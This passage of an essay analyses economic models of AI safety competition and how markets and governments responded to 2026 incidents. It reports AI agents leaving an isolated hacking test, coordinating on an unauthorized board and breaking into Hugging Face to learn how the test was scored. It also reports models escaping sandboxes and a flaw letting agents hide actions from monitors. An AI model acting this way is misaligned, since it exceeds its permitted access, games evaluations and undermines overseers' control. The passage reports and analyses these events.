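These cases are famous because something went badly wrong or, in Tylenol's case, because the company handled it unusually well. There is no lawsuit to study when a manager pays for an incinerator, or when one skips it and is never found out. We therefore can't estimate from these four companies how often firms choose safety, and Shapira and Zingales don't claim to. They chose DuPont because theory suggested that such a well-regarded company was among the least likely to do serious harm. That makes it useful for finding gaps in the theory, but not for estimating how common such conduct is.

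Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose a large manufacturer receives 1,000 internal warnings a year, and ten of them concern faults that will eventually kill someone. Investigators who later read those ten will find that every one appears to have been right. The manager who received all 1,000 knew only that about one in a hundred would prove serious. This excuses Boeing's failure to answer some of the engineers' questions before the first crash. It is a weaker excuse for the months afterwards, when the FAA had quantified the danger, or for DuPont, which had already found C8 in the tap water and could have paid for more research.

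The records are incomplete. Lawyers choose documents that help their clients, and one party's committee staff wrote the congressional report on Boeing. DuPont trained its employees to avoid leaving written records, so the worst discussions may be missing. Innocent explanations may also be missing if nobody thought to write them down. Even a complete file would not show how likely DuPont's executives privately thought they were to be caught, although their decision depended on it.

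## Economic models of safety and competition among AI developers

The managers in these cases mostly weighed the cost of a precaution against the chance of being caught without it. An AI developer also has to consider what its competitors will do while it stops to test a model. People in the industry disagree about whether this competition makes AI safer or more dangerous.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company does well by taking safety seriously and the others copy it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, explain why safety might be good for business. A company with a reputation for safety will probably find it easier to attract skilled staff and customers, and its safety research may help it satisfy regulators. The research can also improve the product. Developers began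 training models on human feedback partly to make them safer, and found that it also made them more helpful.

But these benefits may lead developers to favour safety research that helps sell their products. Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about human feedback. None was specifically about the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another, a subject the researchers expected companies to have little incentive to study. Developers don't publish all their research, so the count is only a rough guide to their priorities.

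Some critics in AI policy expect AI companies to put profit first, whatever their founders intend. A frontier developer needs billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and the investors and technology companies that provide it expect a return. If a developer keeps holding back profitable models to protect the public, these backers can fund a less cautious competitor instead. On this view, only companies that maximize profit stay at the frontier, even if all their employees are sincere about safety.

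Even a company that cares only about profit will take precautions that are profitable, so the disagreement is largely about how often safety is profitable when competitors are close behind.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) while working at OpenAI. They describe how AI developers could enter a "race to the bottom", an idea they credit to a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. If one company cuts spending on safety to move faster, its competitors fall behind, so they cut theirs too. The companies may end up in the same order as before, but with more dangerous products.

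Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers already make them pay for much of the harm a dangerous drug would do. AI developers faced much weaker pressures of this kind in 2019.

### The advantage of releasing first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms whose new AI products may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product immediately, or test it and release it later. The first to release keeps more of the market. An unsafe product causes an accident as soon as it is on sale, and its developer then pays for some of the harm and withdraws the product.

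Suppose each product has an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, and testing always reveals whether it is. A firm with no competitor earns $100 million in each of two periods if its product is safe, but an accident costs it $450 million. If it releases an untested product, it therefore loses an average of $10 million in the first period (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 450 = −10).

If both firms release at the same time, each has half the customers, so its profits and accident costs are half as large. If only one releases early and both products prove safe, the early firm keeps 70% of the market in the second period. The table shows a firm's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

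| | Competitor waits | Competitor releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 48.0 | 35.2 |
| Firm releases now | 50.8 | 43.0 |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its competitor does. Both therefore release untested products and earn $43 million each, although each would have earned $48 million if both had waited.

The result depends on how much a firm gains by being first. There is a 64% chance that both products are safe, and if they are, the early firm gets an extra 20% of a $100 million market. Its expected gain is $12.8 million, more than the $10 million it loses by skipping the tests. If the early firm kept only 60% of the market, the expected gain would be $6.4 million. Each firm would then wait if it expected the other to wait, and release if it expected the other to release, so a credible promise to wait could be enough to stop the race. If the early firm kept 55%,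 each firm would wait whatever it expected the other to do.

Similar technology makes a race more likely. If the two products were certain to be both safe or both unsafe, the chance that both were safe would rise from 64% to 80%, and the gain from being first would rise from $12.8 million to $16 million.

Competition can also make firms wait too long to release a product. When products are similar and tests are unreliable, a firm may learn more from a competitor's release than from its own tests, so each may wait for the other to release first. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry" because the firms would earn more in total if both released. The public may still be better off if the firms wait, since an accident could harm many people outside the firms.

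The outcome also depends on how much of the harm a firm pays for. In the example, an early release loses money in the first period only if an accident costs the firm more than $400 million. If the firm had only $300 million to lose, releasing immediately would earn it $20 million on average, and even a monopolist would skip the tests. A valuable reputation can raise the cost above $400 million, but only if customers would leave after an accident.

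Nobody knows how much AI developers gain by being first. Choi and colleagues argue that early users provide data that improve a model, and that people find it inconvenient to switch once an assistant has learned their habits. Askell and colleagues note that companies that enter a market later often do better, because they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes. If that is true of AI, a developer would lose much less by delaying a release to test it.

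### Who gains from a safer model

Many people use a developer's model through another company. A travel agency, for example, might pay for access to a model and use it to run a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, customers will probably blame the agency. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several such businesses, which compete with each other. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each business over the fee that business will pay. The businesses can add their own safety training, and they bear the losses from accidents, including damage to their reputations.

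The developer may spend too little on training because it receives only part of what the training saves the businesses. Suppose the training would cost $6 million and save five businesses $2 million each. It is worth doing because it saves $10 million in total. But if the developer can recover only half of that through higher fees, it would lose $1 million, so it skips the training.

The businesses that deal with the public generally spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others, which benefits that business but not the industry. Competition therefore encourages safety among these businesses, but the developer, whose training would protect all of their customers, may still do too little. A legal minimum would increase safety spending, but Tsoy warns that a strict one might drive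 the developer out of the market.

In the main version of the model, the developer's own reputation never suffers. This assumption is probably too pessimistic for frontier developers, which also sell chatbots under their own names. But Tsoy finds similar results when the developer is liable for accidents.

### Whether users can see the danger

Businesses that run chatbots soon learn about accidents, but ordinary users may depend on journalists to tell them which products are unsafe. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a population of developers who choose whether to make safe products and a population of users who choose whether to adopt them. Users can pay for careful reporting, follow free reporting that is no more accurate than a coin toss, or ignore the news. Developers and users copy whatever has worked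 well for others.

Suppose a developer earns $40 from each user who adopts its product, and making the product safe costs an extra $10 for each potential user. (These amounts are in the same proportion as in the model.) Careful reporters correctly identify a product as safe or unsafe 90% of the time. Users who follow them therefore adopt a safe product 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time, so safety brings in an extra $32 from each of them. Other users treat safe and unsafe products alike. Safety pays if

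share of users who follow careful reporting × $32 > $10,

or if more than about 31% of users follow it. If the reporters were right only 70% of the time, the share would have to exceed 62.5%. If they were right 60% of the time, safety would never pay, even if every user followed them.

Once most products are safe, users have little reason to pay for reporting, so they start to adopt every product. Unsafe developers then do well until users start following the reporting again. In the main version of the model, 38.6% of starting points led to a market in which every developer made unsafe products and no user adopted any. Smaller simulated populations, whose members sometimes tried a new strategy at random, escaped this outcome.

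Correia da Fonseca and colleagues count only harm to the person who uses the product. Users in their model avoid a chatbot that might give them bad medical advice, but would have no reason to avoid one that might help someone else attack a hospital's computers.

### A catastrophe that hits every firm

Some accidents would harm everyone, including the developer's competitors and people with no connection to the product. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. With more competitors, firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms race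 even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

A simple example shows why they might do this. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe would cost every firm 1,000, and there is a 15% risk of catastrophe whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000, or −65. A firm that stays out while another wins can expect −150. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, each would rather be the winner.

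The expected loss of 150 from a catastrophe is the same whether a firm wins or stays out, so it doesn't affect the firm's choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that the loss from a shared catastrophe cancels out of competitors' decisions. The example leaves out a firm's ability to lower the risk by being careful. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that ability gives the firm some reason to hold back.

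That model also provides some support for a race to the top. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. This doesn't require customers to care about safety, because competitors respond to the reduced pressure. But a firm that can quietly abandon its commitment will have little influence on them. The model may also explain why executives ask for regulation while continuing to race, since a rule that binds everyone would let them slow down without falling behind.

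Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat the division between speed and safety as a single decision. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds better prospects for restraint in a model where two firms can observe each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger as long as AI capabilities stay behind it. If either firm's capabilities get ahead of it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low, but racing is not stable when the risk is high, because a firm does better by slowing down. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

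Profit-seeking firms could still accept a very high risk of disaster. Suppose their profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and 5% if they kept pace with safety research. If the risk from racing were constant, both firms would prefer to keep pace only when that risk was more than about 5% a year. They count only their own lost profits, so they would accept far more danger than most of the public probably would.

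Secrecy makes restraint harder still. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its competitor responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore stress the value of transparency about what developers' unreleased models can do.

### Everyday failures and catastrophes

The models suggest that reputation should be much better at preventing everyday failures than catastrophes. If a chatbot often invents facts or leaks private conversations, its users will notice and can switch to a better one. The developer loses business but has time to improve. Tsoy's model covers only failures of this kind and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

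Customers cannot learn about catastrophes in the same way. Askell and colleagues point out that waiting to see which systems fail is dangerous if one failure could be irreversible. Most of the victims might never have been customers, and the developer could not lose more than it was worth. If the catastrophe also destroyed its competitors, customers would have no safer company to switch to. A developer that suddenly got far ahead might not need customers' approval if it could use its system to overpower competitors or seize resources.

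Some precautions protect against both everyday failures and catastrophes. Better security, for instance, can prevent the theft of customers' files and of the model itself. But a developer could handle everyday failures well and still neglect catastrophes, just as a mine operator could prevent minor injuries but ignore the risk of a methane explosion.

Reputation can prevent a catastrophe only if people reward or punish developers beforehand, based on their precautions and near misses. Employees can do this better than most customers because they can see how a developer tests its models, and some would leave a careless developer. None of these economic models includes such employees, or executives who would give up profit to avoid harming people. Askell and colleagues consider it implausible that companies care only about profit, but mostly assume it to examine the worst case. They warn that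 the assumption can be self-fulfilling.

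## How customers, investors and governments have responded to AI developers

In 2026, customers, investors and governments had reason to reward or punish several AI developers. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and xAI came under investigation because its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of real people without their consent. The responses are hard to interpret because the developers were also winning customers with better models.

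### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years with the company. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

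On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier that could endanger national security, and cut it off from other agencies and contractors. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien, 2026). On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

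Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Ordinary users could not check who was right. After several days of criticism, OpenAI said it would add contract wording against domestic surveillance of Americans.

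Anthropic's two restrictions mostly protected third parties, such as people a weapon might kill by mistake. The dispute therefore tested whether other customers would reward a developer that gave up a large customer to protect strangers.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it in public. The law in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that it did not cover a company openly enforcing its contract. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and nobody had rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once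 the Pentagon was running it.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. This law also covers suppliers that might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also accepted the Pentagon's worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. They disagreed with Lin about why the government acted, attributing its decision to the contract terms and not to Anthropic's public statements.

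The California ruling largely removed the government-wide ban, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

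If the ruling stands, a developer that builds safety restrictions into a model risks losing much more than the contract under negotiation. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that a contractor would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the label. Unlike the officials who acted against Cruise to protect strangers, officials here penalized restrictions meant to protect them, so government pressure can also make safety more expensive.

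### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the business harm that Anthropic's executives claimed when the company sued in March. They expected to lose more than $150 million in yearly Pentagon revenue almost immediately. One financial technology customer had halved a $10 million contract, and negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions had run into trouble. More than 100 business customers had asked what the blacklisting meant for them. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

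The executives had reason to emphasize these losses because they were asking the court for urgent protection. Four days before the company sued, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, had assured readers that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Both statements could be true. Amodei was describing a narrow reading of the label, under which contractors had to avoid Claude only in their work for the Pentagon. Rao was allowing for customers who would read it more broadly and drop Claude altogether to be safe. Lin's injunction came within a month, so nobody found out how many customers would have left.

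### What ordinary users did

ChatGPT users reacted quickly to OpenAI's deal. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), which uses data from the research firm Sensor Tower, reports that US uninstalls of the app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States that day, and on Monday it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. The table shows the day-to-day changes in the American figures.

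| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |

Claude's downloads rose by 37% one day and 51% the next, roughly doubling in two days, and its in-app subscription revenue rose by about 60%. ChatGPT's downloads returned to Thursday's level on Saturday. Some of the fall in its daily users was probably the usual weekend lull, since the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier.

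ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%, while ChatGPT's would have shrunk by only 1%. A small developer can therefore gain a lot from a reputation for good conduct, even when its larger competitor loses little from a bad one.

Claude's rise had other causes besides the dispute. The app ranked 124th in Apple's store on 28 January and had climbed most of the way to the top by 22 February, before the ban. Anthropic had also just released a tool that let people transfer the information another chatbot had stored about them, which made it easier to switch.

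The organized boycott of ChatGPT is even harder to measure. Its organizers, QuitGPT, claimed 2.5 million supporters, but FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this included people who had only promised to stop using ChatGPT or had shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users, though possibly a larger share of its paying subscribers, since most users pay nothing. The campaign also began before the Pentagon deal, over donations to a pro-Trump political group by OpenAI's president and his wife, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

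ChatGPT's share of the American market for mobile AI apps was falling well before any boycott, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* Attributing every user lost in March to the Pentagon deal would therefore include many who would have left anyway.

The data firm YipitData followed a panel of subscribers over a longer period. Of the 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of December 2025, 24.7% were paying only for Claude six months later, and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. Of the much larger group who had been paying only for ChatGPT, 80.4% were still subscribers. People who already knew both products clearly tended to prefer Claude, but that may have been more because of the product's quality than because of the Pentagon.

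### Why Anthropic's revenue rose

Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of about 80 times in the first quarter, according to Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026). At that rate, they would have roughly tripled in three months. By the end of July, revenue was running above $65 billion a year, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The $150 million that executives had expected to lose from the Pentagon was about 0.2% of that.

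Anthropic's growth in that first quarter is weak evidence that customers rewarded it for its stand, because almost two of the three months had passed before the ban and most of the company's revenue did not come from people downloading its app. *The Inference Bottleneck*, a 2026 model of competition in AI markets, puts the split at about 80% from businesses and 20% from consumers. If a company with those proportions and revenue of 100 doubled its consumer sales, its revenue would rise to 120. To reach 300, it would need another 180 from elsewhere.

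Much of that probably came from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, was already bringing in $2.5 billion a year in February, according to press reports cited in the same paper. In Zou's survey in June, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks but only 7% of users overall, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. If many people had moved to Claude on principle, we would expect it to have gained a bigger share of other tasks too. Zou did not run the same survey before the dispute, so we cannot tell how much each share changed.

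Trust may still have helped Anthropic win business customers. Amodei told Fortune that the company's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers, and an Observer opinion article argues that companies choose Claude because it behaves consistently. But a bank that wants a model that won't damage its software is protecting itself, and might pay nothing to protect people the military might watch or kill.

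App reviews also suggest that users had more mundane concerns. In *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), 47.7% of 5,037 Claude reviews were negative, compared with 30.9% of the ChatGPT reviews. Across the apps in the study, words such as "limit", "account" and "subscription" were common in negative reviews. A person might download Claude because of the Pentagon dispute and cancel a month later because she kept reaching its usage limits.

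### The break-in at Hugging Face

In OpenAI's most serious incident of the year, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the matter. The agents were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skills in isolation. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

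OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was also investigating several developers. But Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

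OpenAI's reported revenue gives no sign that customers left in large numbers. In August, The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) put revenue at more than $40 billion a year. In late September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gave a figure almost 75% higher. A rise that large in about six weeks would be remarkable even for OpenAI, and the two reports may not have measured revenue in the same way. The later report also relied on unnamed sources.

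Neither figure shows what revenue would have been without the incident. OpenAI began releasing a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. Suppose the break-in had cost the company 5% of its $40 billion in revenue, or $2 billion, and the new model had brought in $32 billion. Revenue would still have reached $70 billion, and the loss could not be seen in the total.

The loss was probably small, though. The agents harmed another company, not the businesses that pay for ChatGPT. Customers who wanted a safer supplier also had no obvious alternative. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Some buyers may even have seen the break-in as proof of how capable OpenAI's models were.

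### Grok

Customers may have wanted the conduct that got xAI into trouble. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X, which xAI owned, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, usually without those people's consent, and it often did. Some of the images appeared to show children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. Because the requests came from its own users, xAI had much the same incentive as the garages that passed polluting cars.

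Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, officials in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. Yet the company had little trouble raising money. On 6 January 2026, with the scandal already in the news, it announced that it had raised $20 billion, though investors had probably agreed to most of this earlier. Six days later Hegseth said that the Pentagon would use Grok. In February xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" terms that Anthropic was resisting. That same month SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion.

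The European Union can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly revenue under its law on online platforms. For a company with revenue of $3 billion, the maximum would be $180 million, less than 1% of what xAI had just raised. Fines and lawsuits can take years, so the eventual cost may be much higher than it looked in early 2026, but investors and the Pentagon went ahead with xAI before that cost was known. The temporary blocks probably mattered more, because they immediately cut xAI off from users until it changed the product.

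SpaceX listed its shares in June, and they closed 19% higher on their first day. The rise is almost no evidence of how investors viewed Grok, because the share price also reflected SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses.

### Share prices and AI incidents

Researchers have had little chance to run event studies on the main AI developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when these incidents happened. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, and its shares have fallen sharply on bad news about its AI. In February 2023, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error about a telescope, they fell by nearly 8% in a day, or about $100 billion, while the wider market fell by about 1%. In February 2024 they fell by more than 4% as the company dealt with complaints about historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model.

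Bard's mistake harmed hardly anyone. Investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had presented its own AI search engine the day before. The episode suggests that investors care a lot about whether a developer can compete, but it is poor evidence that they would punish one for being dangerous. We also cannot infer how investors usually react from two days chosen because the price fell. An event study would have to include all the incidents after which the price did not move.

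Investors have also reacted badly to the prospect of more caution. In September 2026, after a series of hacking incidents, four leading American developers endorsed a possible pause in AI development. Global markets dipped the following Monday. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, attributes the dip to worries that a slowdown would hurt the economy. This evidence covers only one day and includes no careful comparison. Still, a developer that proposes to slow down may frighten shareholders more than one that carries on after an accident.

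### The price of Anthropic's shares

Investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion in February 2026, two weeks before the ban, and reportedly at more than $900 billion by the time the D.C. Circuit ruled. The judges cited the higher figure when they doubted that the label had done much harm to the company's reputation. That inference is weak, because demand for Claude was growing so fast that the valuation could have doubled despite serious harm. Anthropic itself warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

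Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It had sold them for $83 each, and they opened at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The listing and a private share sale raised $107.3 billion, more than any company had raised in a listing before (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The day before the listing, a group of scientists had published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

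The price shows that many investors expected Anthropic to make a lot of money, and evidently did not think its safety commitments or its fight with the government, both of which they knew about, would ruin the business. But if Anthropic cared less about safety, it might be worth $2.2 trillion or only $1.8 trillion, and a price of $2 trillion is equally consistent with either. To tell which, we would need to know what investors would have paid for the same company with a different policy. The 34% jump mostly means that the company and its banks had set the initial price below what buyers were willing to pay, not that investors approved of anything Anthropic did that day.

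Opinions about future profits also differed widely. The research firm New Constructs had said in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, about a fourteenth of the opening value. A disagreement that large could easily hide any premium or discount for safety.

The share price is an even worse measure of the risk of a catastrophe. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, according to Nolan. An investor who agreed with him might still pay full price for the shares, because such a catastrophe would make her other investments worthless too. Competing firms in the economic models ignore a shared catastrophe for the same reason. Investors should care much more about an accident that ruined only Anthropic. Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers can measure how much the price falls after such incidents, and whether the fall depends on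 who was harmed.

### Trust in one company and trust in all of them

Americans have become warier of AI while using it more. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) summarizes several polls from 2026. Gallup found that nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up sharply from the year before, and that trust in how businesses use AI had fallen after two years of gains. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only sometimes or rarely. Since use kept rising, this distrust has evidently not stopped people from buying the product.

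When surveyed, people do distinguish between AI developers. Of the 592 people in Zou's survey who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher. But 76% of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou, who works for the marketing technology company Profound, concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it rather than through its reputation. The gap could also exist because people who already trust Claude are more likely to try it. Either way, four months after the Pentagon dispute, Claude had a weaker reputation among people who didn't use it than ChatGPT did, which 54% of non-users placed in their top three.

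One developer's failure may still damage the others. In *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, Trent (2026) argues that most people think of AI as a single thing, so they blame all of it when one product goes wrong. The polls fit this argument but don't prove it, because trust might have fallen for other reasons, such as fear of losing jobs.

Experiments provide better evidence. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung told some people about a mistake by a government algorithm and others about the same mistake by a human official. The algorithm's mistake reduced trust in other algorithms more than the official's mistake reduced trust in other officials, apparently because people think AI systems are more alike than humans are. The experiments concerned public services, and users of competing chatbots may know more about how those products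 differ. But the results suggest that AI developers share a reputation more than companies in many other industries do.

That gives each developer a reason to want the others to be careful, as the nuclear operators had after Three Mile Island, but also makes it harder for any of them to get credit for being careful. When Amodei proposed new rules for the industry in September, the technology investor Gavin Baker accepted that he was sincere but added that the rules would be good for Anthropic's business. Other critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers would protect their lead.

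## What AI developers did when safety cost them money or time

Baker and Sacks were judging the leading developers' proposals. Developers' actions are better evidence of how much money or time they will give up for safety, and in 2026 several of them delayed a product, stopped training a model or loosened one of their own rules. Their motives are still hard to determine, because even a company that cares only about profit will pause if another scandal would cost it more than the delay. It therefore helps to know whether the public had already learned of a problem when the company acted.

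The table lists the main costs that developers accepted. It describes them as time or lost sales because outsiders can only guess at the dollar amounts.

| Decision | Date in 2026 | Likely cost | Before or after public exposure? | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training | August | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | After | Lawsuits, official inquiries |
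| Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training | August | Several weeks | After | Lawsuits from the organizations its models had breached |
| Meta delayed its Muse model | Known by mid-September | Unknown | Apparently before any accident | An unfinished product, the case against regulation |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Before the latest escape became public, but after earlier ones had | Official inquiries, a planned share listing |
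| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Sales of a new flagship model | Before release | Complaints from customers |
| Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organizations | November | Sales to everyone else | Before release | Liability for misuse |

### OpenAI's two pauses

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. OpenAI announced this on 18 August, a month after the break-in at Hugging Face became public. The pause lasted two weeks and covered one kind of training, for models that OpenAI meant to release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later, so customers hardly had to wait.

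The second pause was broader. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Associated Press connected this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. But the dates suggest that OpenAI was responding quickly to the new escape, since it stopped training that day and told the public several days later.

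OpenAI used the 11-day pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and blocked internet access. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. OpenAI's disclosure led to a public record of the flaw and updated versions of the tool, which helped protect people outside the company.

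Nobody outside OpenAI decided whether it was ready to resume training. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had been training again for three weeks. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but the two organizations had not checked the fixes.

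A purely selfish company might well have paused too. Suppose OpenAI's next model would add $30 billion a year to its revenue, and the 11-day pause delayed its release by 11 days. That would postpone about $900 million of revenue and a smaller amount of profit. If another serious escape would cost the company $20 billion, the pause would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one by 4.5 percentage points. After several escapes in one summer, OpenAI could easily have expected a reduction that large.

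### Delayed and restricted models

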